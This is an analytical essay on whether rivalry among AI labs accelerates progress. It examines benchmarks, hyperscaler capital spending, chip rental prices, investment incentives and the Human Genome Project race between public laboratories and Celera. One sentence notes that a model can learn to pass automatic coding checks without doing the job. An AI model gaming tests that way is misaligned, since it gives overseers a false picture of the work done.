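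Public scores can reduce duplicated work, because a rival's results on a well-known test are one of the few outward signs of which methods are worth trying. OpenAI's results were such a sign for reasoning models. Singh and colleagues accept that leaderboards have driven progress in computer science, and they told the NeurIPS conference that large-scale testing by users can give a valuable signal if the organisers do it properly. Arena's visitors also help labs by trying out unfinished models and showing where they fall short.

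Whether a target helps depends on the easiest way to raise the score. Contributors to the chess program Stockfish have spent more than a decade optimising a single score, and the program kept improving because that score measures how well it plays. When people vote between two short replies, the easiest way to win more votes is often better formatting, especially when the leading models are so close that most voters can't tell which answer is more accurate. Public question sets have a similar problem once they are old, because a lab can train on near copies of the questions.

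Long software tasks are a much better target, provided that the code is new to the model and someone runs the finished program to see if it works. A model can hardly do well on them without planning and correcting its own errors. The same abilities help labs run experiments, so a lab that competes on these tasks is also building a better research assistant. The leading models also still have a lot of room to improve. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differed by 40 points or more on 14 of the *ExpertCrowd-SWE* tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT-6 ahead on six. Each lab could gain a lot by matching its rival on the tasks where it trails, which would be real progress even if it is partly catch-up.

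Coding benchmarks need careful grading, because a model can learn to pass the automatic checks without doing the job. Private question sets are harder to train on than public ones, but a lab may gain little from winning if the questions test obscure facts. Willison reports that Karpathy has suggested ranking models by what OpenRouter's customers choose to pay for. Those customers have real work to do and lose money if they choose badly. But their choices also depend on price, and one very large customer could change the ranking by switching models.

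Arena has moved some way from votes on single replies. By October 2026 it was also measuring factual accuracy and the performance of AI agents, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). One of the new measures, described in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, is how often the commands an agent types into a computer fail, and adding emojis to replies doesn't improve it.

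## Has rivalry brought in money and chips that would not otherwise have come?

Labs can compete for rankings, researchers and customers without advancing the frontier. Investors' money is more likely to make a difference, because it can pay for chips that nobody would otherwise have made. If companies spend more for fear of losing to one another, rivalry can increase total effort, and it could advance the frontier faster than a monopoly would, even if it wastes more money.

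### How much more money?

The largest cloud and internet companies, often called hyperscalers, do most of the building. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives their combined capital spending, meaning spending on long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips.

| Year | Capital spending | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | – |
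| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | –3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% |

The figure for 2026 must be partly a forecast, and some of the spending is unrelated to AI. Still, the rapid growth came after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The hyperscalers' spending was flat for a year, then grew fivefold in three years. If it had kept growing at its average rate from 2020 to 2023, about 17 per cent a year, it would have reached about $245 billion in 2026. Epoch AI expected AI spending by all companies to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year during 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's output.

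Most of this money came from outside the frontier labs. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Their free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was $62 billion over the previous twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. The companies could otherwise have returned that money to shareholders through dividends or buybacks. They are also borrowing and selling shares to pay for data centres, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026).

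Extra spending bought far more chips in 2025. Hyperscalers' capital spending rose by about 70 per cent, and by Epoch AI's estimate the world installed 2.7 times as much AI compute as in 2024. Extra spending can push up prices instead, as Goolsbee found with scientists' pay, but chipmakers can expand production faster than universities can train researchers, and each new generation of chips does more per dollar.

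### New chips and a bigger share of them

OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, and Anthropic's has probably grown faster. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. A lab that triples its compute while the world does the same only keeps its share. To grow fourfold, it must also raise its share by a third:

4 = 3 × 1.33

The lab's chip count quadrupled because the total number of chips tripled and the lab's share rose by a third. These two factors multiply, so logarithms are the natural way to divide the growth between them. The logarithm of 3 is 79 per cent of the logarithm of 4, so 79 per cent of the lab's growth comes from the general expansion and 21 per cent from its larger share. The split is less lopsided if we count chips instead. A lab that went from 100 chips to 400 would have reached 300 by keeping its share, so the expansion accounts for 200 of its 300 extra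 chips, or 67 per cent. By either method, most of the growth came from the general expansion.

The larger share had to come from other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five labs with the most compute had less than half combined. The rest went to things like smaller developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems, robotics and biology.

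Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 moved existing chips from another lab. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had trouble connecting the site to its other data centres because of communication delays and mismatched chips. If so, xAI gave up little research by renting out the chips.

Labs can't keep raising their share of the world's compute for long. In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs together start with a fifth of it and grow fourfold a year while the world's stock triples. They double their share in about two and a half years and have about 80 per cent within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the world's stock does. Keeping up fourfold growth would then mean more than doubling the world's spending on compute every year, even after allowing for better chips. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible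 only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

This division between new chips and a larger share doesn't measure how much rivalry contributed. Cloud companies built partly because of the labs' orders, so rivalry may explain some of the 79 per cent. Labs also gain share when more people want their products, so rivalry may not explain all of the 21 per cent.

The difference matters a lot for pace. Suppose rivalry only gave a lab its larger share, and its compute would otherwise have tripled each year. With a parallelisation exponent of one half and the same fraction of its compute going to research, the lab's research without rivalry would be 13 per cent slower after one year and 25 per cent slower after two. If its compute would have only doubled each year, research would be 29 per cent slower after one year and 50 per cent slower after two.

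### What happened to chip prices

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of the 30 per cent rise in hourly chip rental prices in 2026. By April chips were so scarce that SemiAnalysis, in *The Great GPU Shortage*, compared renting a large group of linked chips to buying drugs.

OpenAI expected to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. If it had paid 30 per cent more for every chip-hour, it would have got only 2.3 times as much compute. Contracts signed before prices rose would have protected it from part of the increase.

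Bidding between labs was one reason prices rose, and more expensive memory was another. IntuitionLabs reports that contract prices for two of Nvidia's older chips, the H100 and H200, rose by about 40 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026, partly because Samsung and SK Hynix charged more for the fast memory that AI chips need. Higher memory prices also raise the cost of a data centre, so some of the extra capital spending in 2026 bought no extra compute.

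By late autumn, short-term and long-term prices had moved in opposite directions. The figures in the table come from IntuitionLabs, the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 (*英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成*, 2026), and two Chinese financial news services, 中财网 (*AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期*, 2026) and 财联社 (*英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌*, 2026). The B200 is a newer and faster Nvidia chip.

| What customers rented | Period | Change in price |
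|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, on contract | October 2025 to March 2026 | up about 40% |
| H100 | Year to November 2026 | up nearly 60% |
| B200, by the hour | Three months to early December 2026 | up 40% |
| B200, on demand | 8 to 24 November 2026 | down 9% |
| Some of Nvidia's most advanced server chips, for several years | A few weeks in November 2026 | down 30 to 40% |

The hourly price depends on how scarce chips are today. The price of a multi-year contract depends more on how scarce people expect them to be later, and on borrowing costs. So chips were still scarce at the start of December, but owners were less confident the scarcity would last.

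财联社 gives three reasons for the fall in long-term prices. A new American export rule left more chips for sale inside the United States, borrowing became more expensive, and delays in building data centres reduced AI companies' demand. None of these means that the leading labs had stopped competing for compute. When SpaceX cut its hourly price for small clusters from about $15 per chip to between $10 and $12, Elon Musk said that prices for the large clusters used to train models were still rising.

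### Fear of losing or hope of profit?

A company with no rivals would also have good reason to build if it expected to earn money from AI and had customers waiting. In October 2026 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and said the company's cloud business could reach a trillion dollars of revenue within five to ten years. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

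Much of the spending also comes from companies that rent chips to labs. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A cloud company can make money whichever lab wins, though it may lose business if a competing cloud has more chips. Fitzgerald found that executives at Amazon and Google did not mention superintelligence on their October 2026 earnings calls.

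Other statements sound more like fear. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors that the risk of under-investing was dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said on a podcast that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the higher risk. Both were defending very large spending. Pichai also said that Google could use any spare capacity elsewhere in its business, which makes over-building cheaper for Google than for a lab with no other use for it. Zuckerberg has also cited profit, and Invezz quotes him as saying that a significantly larger investment "is very likely to be profitable".

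In 1962 Kenneth Arrow set out what is now a standard reason to expect a monopolist to invest less than a company with rivals. A monopolist that improves its product mostly replaces its own sales, but a company with rivals can also take theirs. Suppose a better model needs $10 billion of extra compute. A lone firm earns $20 billion from its present model and would earn $28 billion from a better one, so the extra $8 billion doesn't cover the compute. Now suppose two rivals earn $8 billion each. If only one builds the better model, it earns $24 billion and the other earns nothing. If both build it, they earn $11 billion each. Whatever its rival does, each firm is better off building the model, even after paying for the compute.

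| What happens | Spending on new compute | Profit after that spending |
|---|---|---|
| Lone firm keeps its old model | $0 | $20 billion |
| Lone firm builds a better one | $10 billion | $18 billion |
| Neither rival builds | $0 | $8 billion each |
| One rival builds | $10 billion | $14 billion for the builder, $0 for the other |
| Both rivals build | $20 billion | $1 billion each |

Each rival does better by building, whatever the other does, so they spend $20 billion where a lone firm would spend nothing. Both are poorer as a result, but the money buys chips that would not otherwise have been bought.

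In this example, the lone firm doesn't build the better model because it would bring in few new customers. If the model raised the firm's earnings from $20 billion to $35 billion, the firm would build it even without a rival. Rivalry would then add only the other firm's $10 billion, and that firm might spend some of it repeating the same experiments.

Arrow's reasoning fits Google best, because chatbots can replace some of its searches, and search advertisements earn most of its money. Chittum reports that Google Search grew by 12 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, down from 19 per cent in the first, and that investors fear AI is taking its customers. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, but ChatGPT came from OpenAI, which had no search business to protect. If Google had been the only lab, large chatbots would probably have come later. OpenAI had almost no older product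 to replace, so it would have wanted to build them even without a rival.

A firm without rivals also has less to lose by waiting to buy compute. AI chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so a firm that waited a year could expect to pay about $7.7 billion for compute that costs $10 billion now, and would know more about what customers want. A firm with rivals may lose customers while it waits. In 2026, though, waiting would have been a mistake even for a monopolist, because the cost of renting chips rose.

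Investors have not needed the promise of a monopoly to fund AI, although the argument from Bell Labs is that they should be willing to pay for longer and riskier projects if they expect one. Anthropic raised its $141 billion while its rivals were only weeks or months behind.

Analysts have repeatedly underestimated the spending. iTiger's *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* reports that their forecasts of five companies' capital spending in 2027 had risen by an average of 183 per cent, compared with an average revision of 33 per cent over the past decade. Fear of losing to rivals could explain the unexpected spending, but so could demand, since Anthropic's revenue also grew far faster than expected. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (March 2026) noted that analysts couldn't yet connect the investment to clear returns, even though customers wanted more AI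 capacity than the companies could supply.

Most plausibly, ChatGPT revealed a large new market and rivalry made companies rush to serve it. Without rivals, a firm would have built many of the same data centres, but probably later and with more concern for profit.

### How quickly can money become chips?

Most of the capacity that a company opens this year depends on decisions from earlier years. Epoch AI estimated the delays in an essay on why compute growth might slow. A lab could rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands took about half a year. A new data centre took one to two years, and a very large one with its own power plant took two to three. Upgrading a chip factory took about two years, partly because the machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Building a new factory for the most advanced chips took four to five years.

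As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the delay. OpenAI then had about $15 billion worth of compute, which was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but longer delays would push that to around 2035. Investors can shorten the wait by committing money earlier, but they prefer to build in stages and check the returns before paying for more. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

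A sudden rush of money therefore first raises prices and moves existing chips between users, and adds chips later. Rivalry can still speed up construction. xAI, which had started late, bought its own chips to train Grok 3 sooner, and finished the first stage of Colossus in 122 days, when one to two years was normal. Anthropic now uses that data centre, so even a lagging lab's rush to build can end up adding compute to the frontier.

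More money can't remove every delay. Microsoft lowered its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data centre capacity, according to Fitzgerald. 中财网 warns that chipmakers may soon produce more chips than data centres can run. In that case, buying more chips would only add to the number sitting unused, because chips need buildings and electricity before labs can use them for research.

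Spending may also level off without a crash. According to Vanguard, analysts expect the hyperscalers to spend about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and only $1.2 trillion in 2030. If chips keep getting 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, the amount of new compute would then grow by roughly 30 per cent a year, after nearly tripling in 2025.

### Would a bust undo the gain?

Investors became much more cautious in the autumn of 2026. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent in one day in late October, after its earnings and revenue missed forecasts and its spending reached a record. By 22 November, Nvidia's share price had nearly halved from its October peak, according to 星島日報.

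Borrowing also became harder. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, pays about 7 per cent interest on most of its debt, but buyers of the bonds for its next data centres now want 15 to 16 per cent. On a $1 billion loan, the interest would rise from about $70 million a year to at least $150 million, and some planned data centres would no longer be worth building.

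Some companies seem to have rented too many servers. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply", and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports brokers' accounts of start-ups quietly looking for someone to take over their servers. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) reports that, according to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic won't renew its rental of about 50,000 H200 chips. Those chips were only a small part of Anthropic's compute, and it may be replacing them with newer ones.

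Owners can still make money from chips they already have. 中财网 estimates that a cloud company recovers the cost of its chips in about nine months at current hourly rents. Even if rents fell by 40 per cent, it would take 15 months, and Google expects its servers to last six years. But Nvidia is creating part of the demand for new chips itself, by promising guarantees of up to $118 billion to help its cloud customers keep buying. If those customers couldn't pay, Nvidia would bear part of the loss.

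A bust would slow the growth of compute, but the chips already installed would remain. Suppose the world's stock triples again in 2026, from 20 million H100-equivalents to 60 million, on sales of 40 million. If sales then halved in 2027, the stock would still grow by a third, ignoring old chips that wear out. Long contracts would also keep some of the building going. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations, together more than five times its planned capital spending for the year.

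A slump would hurt some labs more than others. If rents fell by 30 to 40 per cent, a lab with cash could get 43 to 67 per cent more compute for the same money. Anthropic could use its large cash reserve to do this, though it would still have to pay the higher prices for compute it had already ordered. OpenAI depends more on investors to cover its losses. If they stopped, it would have to cut research or give up chips, some of which would probably go to its rivals.

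Over a longer period, a boom and bust could leave the frontier with less compute than steady investment would have. In the example below, racing labs start with one unit of compute and quadruple it in each of two years, then increase it by only 30 per cent a year after a crash. A lone lab increases its compute 2.5-fold every year. Each year's progress is the square root of that year's compute, and the last two columns show the totals.

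| Year | Compute, racing labs | Compute, lone lab | Total progress, racing labs | Total progress, lone lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 16 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 21 | 16 | 10.6 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 27 | 39 | 15.8 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 35 | 98 | 21.7 | 24.2 |

The racing labs have less compute than the lone lab from the fourth year on, but their total progress stays ahead until the fifth because they keep what they learned during the boom. The lone lab overtakes them only if it keeps investing at that rate for five years, even though it has no rival and could save money by waiting for better chips.

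## What did the race to sequence the human genome speed up?

Nobody can observe how fast AI would have moved with fewer labs, but the race to sequence the human genome offers a rough before-and-after comparison. In 1990 a group of publicly funded laboratories set out to sequence all human DNA by 2005. They had no serious rival until 1998, when a private company announced that it would do the job by 2001. The public laboratories then moved their own deadlines forward and finished in 2003, two years ahead of their original date.

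The Human Genome Project was the public effort to list, in order, the about 3 billion chemical letters, called bases, that make up human DNA. Its largest funders were the US government and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. In 1996 the heads of the project's largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to publish new sequence within 24 hours so that anyone could use it.

In May 1998, Craig Venter, a geneticist whose institute was sequencing part of one chromosome for the public project, announced that he would lead a rival company to sequence the whole genome in three years. Sulston (2002), in *The Common Thread*, recalls the shock and anger among the public scientists. He directed the Sanger Centre, the British laboratory that had produced a third of the human sequence so far. The instrument maker Perkin-Elmer put $300 million or more into Venter's company, later named Celera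 Genomics. Perkin-Elmer also owned ABI, whose machines almost every genome laboratory used.

### Two ways to read 3 billion letters

Sequencing machines could read only about 500 letters of DNA at a time. To read anything longer, scientists used the shotgun method. They broke many copies of the DNA at random places, read the pieces and had a computer join those whose ends matched. But about half of human DNA consists of sequences that occur more than once, compared with about 2 per cent in bacteria, so many pieces seem to fit in several places.

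The public laboratories assembled the genome in pieces rather than all at once. They cut it into overlapping stretches of about 170,000 letters, grew copies of each stretch in bacteria and mapped where the stretches belonged. They then used the shotgun method on each stretch separately, which kept similar sequences elsewhere in the genome from causing errors when the computer assembled it.

Celera skipped the map and used the shotgun method on the whole genome at once. It cut the DNA into pieces of about 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 letters, and read a few hundred letters at both ends of each piece. Because the two reads from each piece lay a roughly known distance apart, the computer could use them to bridge a repeated sequence in between. After joining the reads into longer stretches, Celera still had to find out where each stretch belonged on the chromosomes.

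Either method requires reading the genome several times. If reads fall at random and cover the genome c times on average, they miss about e^−c of its letters. Twofold coverage misses about 14 per cent, and fivefold coverage about 0.7 per cent. Speed therefore depended mostly on how many machines a laboratory could buy and keep running.

### How the deadlines moved

After Celera's launch, the public project set targets for a working draft and a finished sequence. The draft would cover at least 90 per cent of the genome, with gaps and mistakes. The finished sequence would have no more than one error in 10,000 letters.

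| Date of plan | Target for a draft | Target for the finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | – | 2005 |
| October 1998 | End of 2001 | 2003 |
| March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 at the latest |
| What happened | June 2000 | April 2003 |

The draft target moved by 18 months because of a meeting in Houston in February 1999. The project had then sequenced less than 15 per cent of the genome. Francis Collins, who directed the American institute in charge, the NHGRI, describes the meeting in *Contemplating the End of the Beginning* (2001). He had estimated that the five largest centres could soon make up to 36 million reads a year. At 500 letters each, with three-quarters of the reads succeeding, that came to:

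36 million × 500 × 0.75 = 13.5 billion letters

This would cover the genome four and a half times, enough for a draft. But some centres would have to increase their output tenfold within months, and experience suggested that a laboratory could rarely do more than double or triple its output in a year. The directors argued for most of the day and then agreed.

By September 1999 the public centres had fallen well behind. Their output then rose quickly, and by January 2000 they were reading 1,000 letters a second, or 86 million a day. Celera's scientists reported in *The sequence of the human genome* (2001) that they had read 14.8 billion letters in nine months, an average of about 54 million a day. The public project's peak rate was therefore higher than Celera's average.

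Celera and the public centres announced their results together at the White House on 26 June 2000. The public centres had mapped fragments covering 97 per cent of the genome and assembled the sequence of about 85 per cent, but only 24 per cent was finished. Both sides published papers in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, while the public centres spent two more years filling gaps. Officials had predicted in NHGRI's *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Announces "Working Draft" of Human Genome* (2000) that the sequence would be finished "considerably ahead" of 2003, but it was finished in 2003, as originally planned.

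### Rivalry, money or machines?

ABI's new machine, the 3700, arrived at about the same time as Celera, so dates alone cannot separate their effects. It drew DNA through fine tubes instead of slabs of gel, worked several times faster than the previous model and needed fewer staff. ABI already had a prototype when Venter announced Celera, which the head of ABI had recruited him to run, so the machine helped to create the rivalry rather than resulting from it. ABI also sold the 3700 to the public centres, which relied on it and a similar machine from Amersham to increase their output, although the machines worked badly in their first few months.

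It is harder to tell whether Celera's entry brought in new money. On 13 May 1998, five days after news of Celera spread, the Wellcome Trust doubled the Sanger Centre's share of the genome from one sixth to one third. *Wellcome Trust Announces Major Increase in Human Genome Sequencing* (Sanger Centre, 1998) reports that the Trust added £110 million over seven years, for a total of £205 million, and that it was worried about companies filing opportunistic patents on DNA. But Sulston and the Trust's Michael Morgan had been preparing the request for months, so the timing alone doesn't show that the Trust was responding to Celera. Competition can also discourage funders. Morgan's first fear was that the governors would reject the request because they might see no reason to pay for something a company was about to do anyway.

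More money followed in 1999. The NHGRI awarded $81.6 million to three American laboratories, and the Wellcome Trust arranged for the Sanger Centre to receive £48 million over 12 months. In the Sanger Centre's *UK & America accelerate Human Genome Project for year 2000* (1999), the Trust described this as an adjustment of the centre's funding, so it was probably paying sooner rather than more. The American laboratories had done well in pilot projects, and reviewers had judged their proposals on that record.

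Rivalry best explains why the public side decided to produce a draft first. In December 1994, long before Celera existed, Sulston urged the Wellcome Trust to cover most of the genome by 2001. His American colleague Robert Waterston wanted to do more of the sequencing early and leave the finishing until later. The project had not adopted that approach when Celera appeared, but within five months it had set a target for a draft. Sulston writes that the risk of a company gaining control of the sequence made it more important to publish it quickly.

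Collins disagrees with people who give Celera most of the credit. He accepts that competition was an additional incentive, but calls it "misguided" to suggest that the project had been relaxed before or would not have increased its output anyway. In the summer of 1998, half a dozen laboratories compared draft and finished sequences and found that a draft could answer most of their questions, which was a good scientific reason to produce one early. But Collins led the project that Celera had embarrassed, so he had a reason to play down the company's part. Tim Hubbard, who worked at the Sanger Centre, told Wellcome that Celera's plans created "a real push" to make sure a public version would exist.

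On this evidence, the race probably brought the draft forward by about a year. The new machines and the money made an earlier draft possible, but the laboratories would have had less reason to accept the risks they took in Houston without a rival. The effect on the finished sequence was probably smaller. Its target date moved from 2005 to 2003 in October 1998, when the machines and Celera were both new, and did not move again when the race was most intense.

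### Was the second sequence a duplicate?

The public draft cost about $300 million worldwide, according to the NHGRI. Perkin-Elmer put at least as much into Celera, although some of that paid for Celera's business of selling data. As in the drug races, both sides paid for most of the same work. The 16 public centres had divided the genome among themselves to avoid overlap, but Celera sequenced all of it again.

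Sequencing the human genome later would have cost much less. *Personalised Medicine*, a review article, gives the NHGRI's estimate that sequencing a second human genome with 2003 technology would have cost up to $50 million. The public project spent $2.7 billion, but that paid for 13 years of work, including mapping, other organisms and new technology.

Venter had suggested avoiding the overlap by having the public laboratories sequence the mouse and leave the human genome to Celera. They refused because a company would then control the human data. But Celera did share the work on the fruit fly with Gerry Rubin's team in California. The team had sequenced 20 million of the fly's 120 million letters, and Rubin let Celera do most of the rest once Venter promised to publish the data.

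Waterston, Eric Lander and Sulston, who all ran public laboratories, later argued in *On the sequencing of the human genome* (2002) that Celera's human sequence was not independent of the public one. Celera had not published an assembly based only on its own reads. It had downloaded the public sequence, cut it into pieces of 550 letters and added them to its own data. The cuts were regular, with each piece overlapping the next by half, so they left none of the gaps that random pieces would, and a computer could easily put them back together. Celera had also used the public project's map to place its sequence on the chromosomes.

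In *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*, Myers, Sutton and colleagues (2002) replied for Celera that they had cut up 677,708 separate public fragments, not the public project's assembled genome. Most of the fragments were only 6,000 to 8,000 letters long, and some contained errors. They said they had used Celera's 27 million paired reads to put everything in order.

Both sides tested their arguments by cutting up public data and reassembling it without Celera's reads. Half of the reassembled sequence lay in stretches of at least the length shown in the table.

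| Who ran the test | What the computer had to reassemble | Length of stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Waterston and colleagues | Chromosome 22, regular pieces, twofold coverage | 421,000 letters |
| Waterston and colleagues | Chromosome 22, random pieces, twofold coverage | about 2,000 |
| Waterston and colleagues | Chromosome 22, random pieces, fivefold coverage | 11,000 |
| Myers and colleagues | Chromosome 22, regular pieces, allowing for errors | 256,000 |
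| Myers and colleagues | Chromosome 22, regular pieces mixed with the rest of the genome | 20,400 |
| Myers and colleagues | All the public data, regular pieces | 6,800 |

Chromosome 22 is only about 1 per cent of the genome, and the public project had already finished it to a high standard. The last row is much closer to what Celera did, and it undermines the claim that the regular pieces carried over the public assembly. But it does not show that Celera could have produced its sequence alone. Myers and colleagues conceded that neither of their assemblies was a completely "pure" use of the whole-genome method.

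Public data probably saved Celera a lot of time. Venter had based his original projections on tenfold coverage, but Celera stopped at 5.1-fold. At the rate it was working, reaching tenfold would have taken more than eight additional months.

Celera's sequence added to the public one. Myers and colleagues counted about 420 million letters that appeared in only one of the two versions, or 15 per cent of the combined sequence. Celera's version also had longer ordered stretches. The public laboratories had rejected the whole-genome method for human DNA before Celera existed, but they later combined it with their own method to sequence the mouse. The best argument for letting rival labs repeat each other's work is that a second team may try a method the first has rejected, as Celera did.

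The hurry may also have lowered quality. Phil Green of the University of Washington, who had argued against the whole-genome method in 1997, wrote in a commentary that competition encourages "shortcuts that may compromise the ultimate result", according to Maher's *Public-Private Genome Debate Resurfaces* (2002). The draft was such a shortcut and would have justified Green's complaint if the project had stopped at the White House announcement, but the public centres went on to finish the sequence.

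### What Celera's restrictions cost

Celera made money by selling access to its data, so some of the genes it sequenced were harder to use. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, measured how much research this prevented. In 2001 Celera held 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced, about 6 per cent of the 27,882 genes in the study. Academics could use them freely for non-commercial research but could not pass the data on. Companies had to negotiate a licence for any product. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, even though the public project was expected to publish the same genes by 2003. Venter said the companies "didn't want to wait for it".

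Williams compared Celera's genes with 2,851 others that the public project had sequenced in 2001, and followed both groups until 2009.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Other genes from 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.24 | 2.12 |
| Genes with at least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| Genes with a well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Genes used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

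If Celera's genes had led to papers and diagnostic tests at the same rate as the others, researchers would have written about 1,400 more papers and laboratories would have offered about 40 more tests. But the public project had sequenced many medically important genes first, so Celera's may have been less promising. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had published on each gene before 2001, the gap shrank from 0.88 papers per gene to 0.33.

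Two other comparisons handle this problem better. Williams followed the same genes over time and found that researchers published more about a gene once it left Celera's control. She also compared the 1,047 genes that the public project released in 2002 with the 635 it released in 2003. Earlier publications about a gene did not predict which year it would be released, so the two groups were probably similar. Researchers soon published equally often on both, but for years afterwards they knew less about the genes released in 2003. The results fit the idea that each extra year of restriction meant a year of research was lost and never made up.

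Williams estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent on the genes they covered. Some scientists may have worked on other genes instead, which would make the total loss smaller. The study also takes Celera's entry as given, so it cannot show whether the race did more good than harm.

The study's averages imply roughly 61,000 papers on all the genes from 2001 to 2009, or 6,800 a year. At that rate, even the high estimate of 1,400 lost papers equals only about two and a half months of research. If the race made the average gene public more than two and a half months sooner, and research followed as quickly as it did for Celera's genes, science probably gained. But the loss was small because the public project released all of Celera's genes within about two years. If the public scientists had accepted Venter's offer and moved to the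 mouse, Celera could have restricted far more genes for much longer.

New treatments took longer than either the draft or the finished sequence. Collins wrote in 2001 that most of the medical benefits were still to come, and that progress in medicine would always be slower than people wished. Finishing a draft a year sooner lets researchers start the next task a year sooner, but it does not shorten the later clinical trials.

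### Which conditions carry over to AI?

The genome had a known length, and the public project could give each part of it to a different laboratory. Twice as many machines could read about twice as many letters, so the parallelisation exponent for that work was close to 1. AI research has no known list of remaining tasks to divide up, and an exponent of one half or less means extra money buys much less speed. The genome case therefore probably overstates how much the new capital in AI can speed up research.

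A fixed goal also made it easier for competitors to win by changing what they delivered. The public laboratories saved 18 months partly by promising a draft first. AI labs can also release a model early to get ahead, though an early release does not always advance the frontier.

The condition AI most clearly lacks is a public competitor. Government agencies and a charity paid for the genome project, and its scientists, who had no profits to protect, raced to keep the data free. No public laboratory trains models at the scale of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Companies that release open-weight models partly fill this role, because customers who can wait a few months have an alternative to paying the leader. But those companies may stop publishing when it no longer suits them, whereas the genome laboratories risked losing future grants if they broke the Bermuda rules.

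Open data is the part of the genome race that least resembles competition between the leading AI labs. Celera could use each day's public sequence as soon as it appeared, while the public centres saw little of Celera's work until 2001. Waterston and colleagues concluded that "When speed truly matters, openness is the answer", although they were defending their own policy. The leading AI labs keep most of their recent methods secret, so a rival cannot build on them as directly as Celera built on the public sequence.

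## Would the frontier move more slowly with fewer rivals?

Unlike the public genome project, AI labs set no deadlines before their race began, so their pace can only be compared with that of an imagined industry. A single lab that held all the leading labs' chips would probably move faster than today's largest lab, but an industry with fewer labs, less money and less pressure might move more slowly.

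### One lab with everyone's chips

Epoch AI estimated how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. It relied mainly on the companies' statements about their electricity use, and filled the gaps with financial filings, outside analysts' figures and its own studies of large data centres. OpenAI reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its compute grew even faster, about 17-fold in the two years, because newer chips do more with the same power.

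| Lab | Compute in December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Gain from holding all five labs' compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 3.5 times |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.9 times |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.1 times |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6.2 times |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10 times |

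The five labs together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If OpenAI had held all of it, its compute would have risen 3.5-fold. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, so it would have needed about 11 months to grow that much by itself:

log 3.5 / log 4 = 0.90 years

The merged lab would therefore have had in December 2025 what OpenAI could expect to have in November 2026. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute (a parallelisation exponent of one half), the merged lab would also work about 1.9 times as fast (√3.5 ≈ 1.87).

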